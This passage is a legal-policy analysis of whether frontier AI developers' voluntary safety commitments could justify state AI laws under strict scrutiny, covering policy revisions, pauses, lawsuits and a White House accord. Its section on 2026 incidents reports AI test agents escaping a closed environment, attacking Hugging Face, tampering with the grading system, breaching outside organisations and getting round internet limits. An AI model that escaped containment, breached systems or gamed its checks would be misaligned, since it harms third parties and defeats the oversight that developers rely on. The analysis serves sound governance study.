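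Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model card on 16 April, 22 days later. The company said the release was experimental and that the documentation would come when the model was generally available. By then it had opened the experimental version to ordinary users of its Gemini app. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments and that outside testers such as the British institute rigorously checked its models, including this one.

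On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The next day, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had for GPT-4o, deep research and others. But the GPT-4o system card came out about twelve weeks after the model, and the one for deep research about three weeks after.

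In each dispute the company argued, in effect, that its promise didn't cover the model in question. Google called its model experimental, OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was below the frontier, and xAI's draft left out everything the company was then building. A statute can define which models it covers, so that the company doesn't decide. OpenAI notes that its voluntary policy, unlike the separate framework it wrote for Californian and European law, does not depend on "specific legal compute thresholds". The delay itself is a weaker argument for a state than a company's ability to exempt a product from its promise by choosing a label for it.

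Some complaints concern the testing itself. In July 2024 Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test their models for the ability to copy themselves, a risk the White House commitments name as one to test for. Meta answered that it did not test for this specifically but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which may be a precursor to self-copying. The article also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

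These claims of rushed testing are more serious than claims of late documents, since a hurried test may miss a danger. They are also harder to prove, because no commitment sets how many days a test must take and OpenAI could say that better tools had made testing faster.

Governments have had trouble getting access to models before release. Companies and governments agreed at a British summit in November 2023 that governments would help to test new models. According to press reports, by the following April Google DeepMind was the only leading developer that had given the British institute any access before a launch. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called such testing a nice idea that was very difficult to put into practice. The agreements of August 2024 partly addressed the problem, but the parliamentarians raised it again over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google reportedly shared with the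 British institute only after the launch. It is doubtful that this broke a promise, because in the Seoul text the companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risk.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more powerful models got ahead of its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, the company called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

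In a footnote to the first version, Anthropic wrote that the danger from other companies' language models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, and gave avoiding a "race to the bottom" as the reason. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe, in which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only after consulting governments.

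A year later the company reviewed its compliance and admitted four shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its page of past versions. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area the company hadn't designed its tests to prove the safety margin that the policy required. It had also replaced the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy's wording may have required an update. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush.

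The pledge to pause stayed in the policy through that rewrite and two smaller ones. In May 2025 Anthropic still promised to pause training if a new model matched or exceeded one that needed stricter security and the security wasn't ready. If temporary measures failed, it would withdraw the model from use or even delete its weights. But it had dropped its 2023 commitment to define the tests for ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, before training any ASL-3 model. It did so in March 2025, about seven weeks before it switched on ASL-3, on the ground that the commitment would "add unnecessary complexity".

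Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now commits to delaying a model in only two situations, both involving models powerful enough to roughly double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until it has matched them. Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which isn't far from how the industry looked in 2026.

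Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that the science of testing had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished. The second reason was "an anti-regulatory political climate". The company had hoped that governments would act as models crossed its thresholds, but they had moved slowly. The third was that the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

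Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and it chose to change the promise openly instead. In the policy, it called the difficulty a "collective action problem" and argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

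The new version also adds promises. Anthropic will publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, have outsiders review those reports in some circumstances, and commission a yearly outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. It publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding", and grades its progress towards them. By April it had met two. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose its board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and it halted some work later that year.

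Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change the same day in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The second version of the policy does contain such a warning. The first had only the emergency exception, which was for a much more extreme situation than a rival with weak safeguards, such as a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe.

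### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about rivals

OpenAI's first framework, published as a beta in December 2023, contained a stopping rule. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), the company would score each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after it added safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, every score after safeguards had to be medium or lower for the company to release a model, and high or lower for it to continue developing one.

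The April 2025 version has two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development. This isn't obviously weaker than the old rule, which also let OpenAI release a dangerous model once safeguards had brought its score down. But the Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI staff, now judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

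The company also changed which risks it tracks. It separated AI self-improvement from the older model autonomy category and kept tracking it. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, partly because no one can study them fully outside classified settings. It dropped persuasion altogether, saying that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions.

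Under the most controversial clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reason was that such a release could raise the overall level of danger and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and noted that testing for disinformation had become voluntary.

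OpenAI's conditions require it to rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These are real limits, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment by June 2026. But two of the conditions become easier to meet as rivals behave worse. Once a rival has released a dangerous model with no safeguards, a second such model adds less to the overall risk, and almost any safeguard OpenAI kept would be more protective than the rival's.

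OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". The framework calls for a public announcement only when the company formally lowers its requirements, so a state's lawyer could argue that a competitor's carelessness might influence a release without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

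Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework at least twice. The February 2025 version describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says the company's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. The September 2025 version mostly expanded the framework, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and paying more attention to models that might resist attempts to control them. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks five months earlier, so two leading companies moved in opposite directions on nearly the same risk.

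### Does a promise count if its maker can withdraw it?

A state may not need to prove that any company broke its word. Under strict scrutiny, a less restrictive alternative must work about as well as the law, and the state can argue that a promise doesn't meet that standard if the company can withdraw it at will. A statute stays in force until a legislature repeals it, whereas Anthropic's board can approve changes to the company's policy after consulting the trust, and the company has to publish the new text only by the day it takes effect. Version 3.0, which ended a pledge to pause that had lasted 29 months, took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, so the public had no advance notice.

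A developer could reply that the video game ratings in *Brown* were just as easy to revoke, and that only Justice Breyer, in dissent, worried that the industry would slip back into noncompliance. It could add that laws aren't permanent either, since Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one before the courts had settled xAI's challenge to it.

The reply works well for promises to publish. Companies have issued dozens of system cards, so a judge can see how the companies behave, and anyone would notice if they stopped publishing. A legislature could then act, and the harm in the meantime would probably be modest.

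That reasoning works much less well for a promise to stop. Game shops followed the ratings thousands of times and lost a sale each time, so the Court had plenty of evidence that they would comply even when it cost them money. By February 2026 there was no comparable evidence for Anthropic's pledge to pause, because the company had always managed to get its safeguards ready. Withdrawal also has different consequences. If shops had dropped the ratings, California could have passed its law the following year and lost little. If an AI developer drops its pledge, a model's weights could spread during the months a legislature takes to pass a bill, and the state could not recall them. Breyer was predicting what the game industry would do, but Anthropic has already withdrawn its pledge, so a state would not have to ask a judge to predict a withdrawal.

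A developer can still make a good case for a milder law aimed only at withdrawal. A state could require companies to give ninety days' notice before weakening a published safety policy, or it could pass a strict statute that takes effect only if a company drops its commitments. Either would burden speech less than a general licensing scheme, and under *Playboy* the government would have to explain why neither would work. A notice period would give legislators time to react, though perhaps not enough. It would not restrain a company that gave notice and then went ahead, or one that had never promised to stop. So the fact that companies can revoke their commitments seems enough to justify some law, but a state would need more to justify requiring its permission for every release.

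### Competition or learning

A second argument is that competition makes these promises unstable, even when companies are sincere. The three developers with the oldest policies all have rules that take their rivals' behaviour into account. A safeguard that slows down one company helps the others, so the company that keeps its promise longest is at the greatest disadvantage. A law that binds all of them would remove that disadvantage.

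The companies' own statements make this argument persuasive. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, and that the best way to implement them is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", possibly through national regulation. If Anthropic challenged a law, the state could use those statements against it as the admissions of an opposing party. If xAI were the challenger, they would be another company's opinion, which a court might not admit as proof of what it asserts, although legislators could cite it in a bill's findings. Developers could also use the same passage, because Anthropic suggested that in the shorter term independent auditors and standards bodies might enforce good practice "via voluntary mechanisms". A challenger would say that the state should let them try.

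Developers can also argue that revisions that look like instability often reflect learning. Some changes clearly improved the policies or made them more detailed, and the companies logged most of them with reasons. The table shows what the main revisions by Anthropic and OpenAI added and what they loosened or removed.

| Revision | Added | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; formal reports on capabilities and safeguards | Full tests every six months instead of three; early signs of self-copying no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically |
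| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | Reports on safeguards; separate tracking of self-improvement | Persuasion; nuclear weapons moved to research; option to adjust if a rival is careless |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing substantial | Protection against sophisticated insiders |
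| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; outside review in some cases; public goals | Unconditional pledge to pause |

The additions are mostly descriptions, reports and reviews, while several of the deletions are rules that could have held up a release or forced the company to spend money on security. Learning alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it should sometimes show a company that it needs a stricter stopping rule. The pattern isn't conclusive, though. Some of the early rules were guesses about models that did not yet exist, and Anthropic had warned in 2023 that its ideas about the higher levels would change. The longer testing interval looks like an honest correction of a bad rule. Sorting the table also takes judgment, and an expert for the other side could fairly move an entry or two.

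The policies have also influenced other companies and legislation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such documents as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rules. A developer can argue that this shows voluntary action working, with companies trying out ideas that others then copy. A state can accept this and reply that the experiment led to a law, as intended.

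If a judge found the record equally consistent with learning and with commercial pressure, the judge would have to resolve the doubt in the challenger's favor under *Playboy*. Anthropic's explanation makes that finding less likely because the company gave both reasons itself. It said that the science had proved ambiguous, which is learning, and that the strictest safeguards were too hard for one company acting alone, which is the problem a mandate is meant to solve.

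A state would still have to show that its law solves that problem. A California or Illinois statute that only requires disclosure does nothing to stop a careless rival from pulling ahead, so the collective action argument supports a binding safety standard far better than it supports existing laws. But a state might struggle to enforce a binding standard against a developer in China or France, and Anthropic's concern was about every developer at the frontier. A challenger could then use the company's own reasoning to argue that the law would slow down responsible American firms without reducing the danger.

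## The 2026 incidents and the pauses that followed

Until the summer of 2026, most complaints about the voluntary commitments concerned late documents, rewritten policies and rushed tests. In July a test at OpenAI went wrong and harmed another company. By December the leading developers had paused and resumed work, asked for binding rules and signed new commitments at the White House. They were also defending two lawsuits, one from groups that want them to stop building more capable models and one from customers who say they broke the law by agreeing to slow down.

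### Tests that reached other companies

In July OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a closed environment. About 1,200 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task without a person directing each step, escaped from it. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and some agents tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes these events and adds that about 95 per cent of the agents ran an internal research model.

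Reuters reported on 9 September that models from Anthropic and Meta had also accessed or tried to access outside systems during tests. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some as early as April.

These episodes give a state an actual harm to cite. California lost *Brown* partly because it couldn't show that violent games hurt anyone, and until July, lawmakers who were worried about frontier models had relied mostly on predictions. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

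A challenger would answer that a break-in at a software company is much less serious than a catastrophe, and that the law already covers break-ins. The victim can sue, and in California a developer can't defend itself by saying that its AI acted autonomously. Liability burdens no speech, so a state would have to explain why it isn't enough. The state's best answer may be Anthropic's statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. If nobody could pay for the damage, liability would be a weak safeguard.

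### Did anyone break a promise?

The OpenAI incident probably broke none of the White House commitments. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, including cyberattack, and a state can hardly accuse OpenAI of neglecting such tests when the incident happened during one. They promised to protect model weights, but nobody stole any. They promised public reports on significant public releases, but most of the agents ran an internal research model. None of the eight commitments is a promise to keep a model under control during testing. A developer could also argue that the commitments lapsed in January.

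Companies are easier to accuse of breaking the Seoul commitments, because each one promised to set its own limits and stay within them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for a model at its Critical level. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, its next flagship, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level. If the research model that attacked Hugging Face had also reached Critical by July, the framework required safeguards during its development, and the escape of hundreds of agents is strong evidence that they fell short. If the model had only reached High, the framework did not yet require those safeguards.

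A state would want OpenAI's internal records on this, especially any that show when staff first suspected that a model might have crossed the High threshold. OpenAI had treated earlier models as High when it couldn't rule out that they had crossed it, so a lawyer could fairly ask whether it was as cautious with the research model.

The Anthropic and Meta episodes are harder to connect to any promise. The safeguards in Anthropic's policy were mainly meant to stop thieves from taking the weights and users from getting help with weapons, not to stop a badly configured test from leading a model into a stranger's network.

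The July attack is therefore weak evidence that the commitments were broken, but fairly good evidence that they were too narrow. OpenAI's agents could have attacked Hugging Face even if the company had kept all eight of its White House commitments. That matters because the state must prove that the danger remains. The challenger would reply that the commitments should be widened, an argument that Justice Kennedy's reasoning in *Playboy* invites. Eleven weeks after the attack, six companies did promise the White House that they would work to stop their models from hacking.

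### The companies stop work

The table pairs each step the developers took between July and the end of September with the promise closest to it. The dates come from the sources already named, OpenAI's incident report, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Nearest promise | Kept or broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
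| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI's rule on safeguards during development | Depends on whether the model had reached Critical |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three breaches | None that fits | Neither |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks; its largest run waits until 28 August | OpenAI's framework | Kept, by OpenAI's account |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks | None that clearly required it | Went further than promised |
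| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI pledge to admit outside evaluators | A new promise | Too early to judge |
| 25 September | OpenAI has paused other work that lets its most capable models use tools | OpenAI's framework | Kept, by OpenAI's account |
| 28 September | Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's framework | Apparently kept |

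A developer could build a good case on the lower half of this table. Before the summer, no frontier company had needed to keep an expensive promise to stop, but now several have. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote for OpenAI that it would slow or stop unsafe work "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework", presenting restraint as something the company's own policy demands. The clearest example is GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope that OpenAI had authorised, and the company gave up a planned release, which is how a safety policy is supposed to work.

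Anthropic halted work that it had never promised to halt. The policy it adopted in February commits it to delaying a model in only two situations, and neither obviously applied. The halt therefore shows very little about whether promises restrain companies, though it counts in Anthropic's favour if a judge is asking how much danger remains.

A state would start with who noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack had ended. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's and covered events going back to April. The claim that companies find and report their own problems is thus weakest for the worst incident. It is stronger for the September one. By OpenAI's account, an agent in a training run got round the limits on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions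 to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and had published a report by the 25th. (The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed American government websites.)

A state could also point out that OpenAI decided by itself that its safeguards were good enough to restart its largest training run, and that 23 days later, in the September incident, another agent got past a control. OpenAI would say that the second escape was minor, that its monitoring caught it, and that its stricter response shows that it is learning. Both accounts are plausible, but no outsider had a say in when the August pause ended, and a licensing law would change that. By December Gray Swan's tracker covered GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that shelving its predecessor delayed that line of models by weeks or months.

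The companies were also under legal pressure. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI responded by pointing to its pause, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The FTC was also investigating, and SB 53 was already in force. Nobody ordered the pauses, but the second half of 2026 tested voluntary commitments combined with a disclosure law and pressure from several hostile officials. A state therefore can't attribute the failures to voluntary commitments alone, and a challenger can't give those commitments all the credit for the pauses, though it can argue that existing law and publicity seem to be enough to make companies stop.

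The pledge of 12 September might address an old complaint, that nobody checked the 2023 commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check whether staff follow safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. If the evaluators publish what they find, a court will have much better evidence than any scorecard offers. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave, and a judge would want to know on what terms it could do so.

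### When a company asks for a law

On 9 September OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules. Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". A state defending an AI safety law could quote that statement in court as evidence that voluntary measures are not enough.

If OpenAI were the challenger, a state could probably use Lehane's statement against it, because the rule on an opponent's admissions (Federal Rule of Evidence 801) covers what an employee says within the scope of his job, and Lehane's job includes speaking about public policy. But OpenAI is an unlikely challenger, since by Lehane's account it has supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A likelier challenger is xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which has a history of suing states, but Lehane doesn't speak for it.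 A trade association could also sue, and a court wouldn't automatically treat one member's opinion as the association's.

Elon Musk may have given the state evidence to use against SpaceXAI. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), in which he wrote, in bold type, that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He also wrote that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make the risks worse. About an hour later Musk shared the essay with the comment "Dario is right". The same evidence rule covers a statement that a party has adopted or shown that it believes. But a three-word comment is weak evidence of adoption, and Musk's lawyers would ask which of Amodei's many claims he meant. Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new abilities from the public.

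Getting the statements admitted is easier than using them to prove that voluntary measures failed. Lehane's sentence is about a future danger, and he did not write that the 2023 promises had failed. OpenAI had already asked for a federal framework on 3 June, in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), so its September appeal wasn't simply a reaction to the July attack. In the same September post, Lehane proposed that the leading companies build voluntary standards at once, "with or without government support", as a complement to legislation. For a state, the more useful passage is about the present. In it he says that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules and calls the result a "fragmented system of private governance".

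Sceptics also doubt OpenAI's motive. In August it asked California to add rules to SB 53, and an expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) accepted that preventing a catastrophe might be part of the reason but questioned whether it was the only one. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observed that well-resourced laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list. Judges trust an admission partly because people rarely say things that hurt them, and asking for a rule that mainly burdens others wouldn't hurt OpenAI. Lehane does ask Congress to exempt start-ups and small developers, which weakens that suspicion but doesn't remove it. The Next Web's point also gives the state a different argument, that if the leading companies already do all these things, a law requiring them adds little to those companies' burden.

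One of OpenAI's proposals would legally require developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models breach during development or testing. This narrow duty follows directly from what happened in July and burdens speech far less than a licensing scheme. The proposal may be awkward for anyone who defends a broad mandate, because a challenger could cite it as a less restrictive alternative that OpenAI supports.

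In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken towards them voluntarily. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei treats his five elements as a minimum and opposes broad federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that would displace state ones. Thezvi also doubts that Anthropic's record justifies its strategy, since in his view the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. A state could quote Amodei as a supporter of legislation, but it would have to be careful about citing him as evidence that voluntary measures failed. He believes that Anthropic's example pushes other companies to behave better, which is close to the challenger's own argument.

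### The White House Accord

The White House responded to the calls for a law with another voluntary commitment, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. They agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and will ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors will oversee both.

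This fills the gap that became clear in July. If a signatory's agents now break into another company, a state can point to a promise that covers the break-in, although the company will say it promised controls, not perfect results.

The Accord is also easier to check than the 2023 commitments. Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates they settled on. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and its board committee "will aim to" meet to review compliance. A company without an auditor on 1 January 2027 will have missed a public deadline, and if it has falsely claimed publicly to have one, the FTC will have an unusually simple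 deception case.

Several weaknesses remain. The government appoints no auditor and sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditors report to the company's own directors, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish their findings. Outsiders may learn that an audit took place but not what it found. The same problem left many zeros in Wang and colleagues' White House scorecard.

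The federal government still relies, fairly openly, on voluntary commitments, the measure that states would call a failure. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that a June order had already set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, and that the president described the September approach as "self-policing". A challenger would use this the way Chief Justice Roberts used New York City's harassment law in *McCullen*, to argue that because another government facing the same problem has chosen a milder measure, the state must explain why that measure isn't good enough.

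The state can reasonably answer that the federal choice rests largely on a fear that regulation would hurt America in its competition with China, and includes no finding that earlier promises worked. President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A government that doubts the danger would see little need for a strict remedy. The signatories themselves accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, much as the 2023 companies accepted that their promises were a stopgap.

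The state's main problem is timing. If it defends a mandate early in 2027, the national scheme, with its outside auditor and deadlines, will be only a few months old, and the first deadlines will have just passed. The companies will ask for time. That request is weak against SB 53, which the governor signed a year before the Accord, but much stronger against a licensing bill that a legislature passes in the spring. Such a bill's sponsors would do well to wait for the first audits and demand to see them. The federal position may change, because Democrats won back Congress in November, and Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that they stress the need to regulate AI.

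### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Amodei's September essay proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Within hours, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in San Francisco. They allege that the exchange was an illegal agreement between competitors, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

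The plaintiffs oppose a "shortcut" that would replace each company's own accountability with collective restraint, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They don't object to safety measures, to a company slowing down by its own decision, or to companies lobbying for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They cite a July statement in which senior employees of several leading laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. That ruling was procedural, and no court has decided whether there was an agreement.

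The suit strengthens one argument for a mandate, that competition makes voluntary promises unstable. The natural private solution is for all the developers to pause together. If antitrust law forbids that, voluntary action can't solve the most important part of the problem. A court shouldn't count a measure as a less restrictive alternative if the companies can't lawfully take it.

How much the law forbids is in dispute. Joint safety testing and sharing information about threats look fairly safe. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. His firm, Vinson & Elkins, is much more worried about an agreement to slow innovation, which it places near the core of what competition law prohibits, according to Legal 500's Spanish-language commentary *Demandados por querer ir más despacio*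 (2026). The suit affects only a collective promise to hold back. It does not excuse a company that neglected its White House or Seoul commitments, because a company can test, publish and guard its weights without its rivals' agreement.

A challenger could use the same point to propose an antitrust exemption as the milder measure, since letting companies talk to one another burdens nobody's speech. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. They have found little support. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* records similar doubts from former officials, including Jonathan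 Kanter, who once ran the Justice Department's antitrust division and says that genuine safety cooperation needs no exemption.

A state can't waive federal antitrust law. Under a doctrine that began with *Parker v. Brown* (1943), it can protect private coordination only if it clearly adopts that coordination as state policy and actively supervises what the companies do. Supervising the pace of AI development is close to regulating it, so state-protected coordination may not be much milder than the mandate it would replace.

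The antitrust defendants' simplest defence is that four executives expressed similar opinions on the same day without agreeing to anything. If the judge accepts this, a state can later quote it against a developer that claims the industry had committed itself to a careful pace. Arguing instead that they had made a real commitment would help the plaintiffs.

### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court. They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model.

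The plaintiffs don't appear to rely on broken voluntary commitments. Public Citizen, one of the four, announced the suit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Neither that announcement nor the press coverage of the complaint mentions a breach of the White House, Seoul or company commitments. The groups invoke California's law against unfair competition and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Their evidence is the recent incidents and executives' warnings, such as Musk's remark in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". They also object to self-regulation in general, arguing that no other industry may regulate its own development of such dangerous products.

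The omission may not mean much, because a private plaintiff suing over a false promise under that California law generally has to show that it relied on the promise. A children's safety charity would struggle to prove that it did anything because of a paragraph about red-teaming. The groups instead say that AI risks forced them to divert resources from other work. Still, their lawyers had good reason to collect damaging facts about the companies, and they evidently thought the executives' warnings would help their case more than the record on the commitments. A state's lawyers might consider whether they could make better use of the same material.

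The case also bears on whether existing law is enough. If the judge dismisses it because the feared harm is too uncertain, a state can argue that it tried its general laws against the danger and they didn't reach it, though a developer will reply that the same uncertainty defeats a mandate too. If the nonprofits win, challengers could argue that existing law works without a new statute, but the order the groups want would restrict developers more than SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 does. It would also raise the same First Amendment questions, because a court order that burdens speech needs a justification just as a statute does.

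## Other industries' voluntary schemes and the time they were given

The best example for a developer asking a judge for more time is the video game industry, whose ratings most shops ignored for about a decade and then mostly followed. In response, a state will cite website privacy, where the FTC waited two years and then asked Congress for a law. It can also cite the chemical industry, where companies that promised to pollute less improved more slowly than companies that made no such promise.

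### Video games

The industry founded its rating board in 1994, but the FTC did not publish a check of whether shops enforced the ratings until 2000. President Clinton had asked for the study on 1 June 1999, six weeks after the Columbine school shooting, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Goes Undercover to Study Ratings Enforcement* (2013). The Entertainment Merchants Association, the retailers' trade group, acknowledges in its *FTC Survey* that the first result "unpleasantly surprised" the industry.

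The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2007) describes the method. A contractor recruited 13- to 16-year-olds across the country and sent each to a shop or cinema. A parent drove the child there but stayed out of the transaction. Afterwards the child reported whether the shop displayed information about ratings, whether anyone asked the child's age, and whether the child was able to make the purchase. The contractor required proof of age and a receipt. For the 2006 results, 657 children tried to buy an M-rated game.

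The table gives the percentage of children who succeeded, with the FTC's results for other products that carried a rating or warning label.

| Survey | M-rated games | R-rated cinema tickets | Music with a parental advisory | R-rated DVDs |
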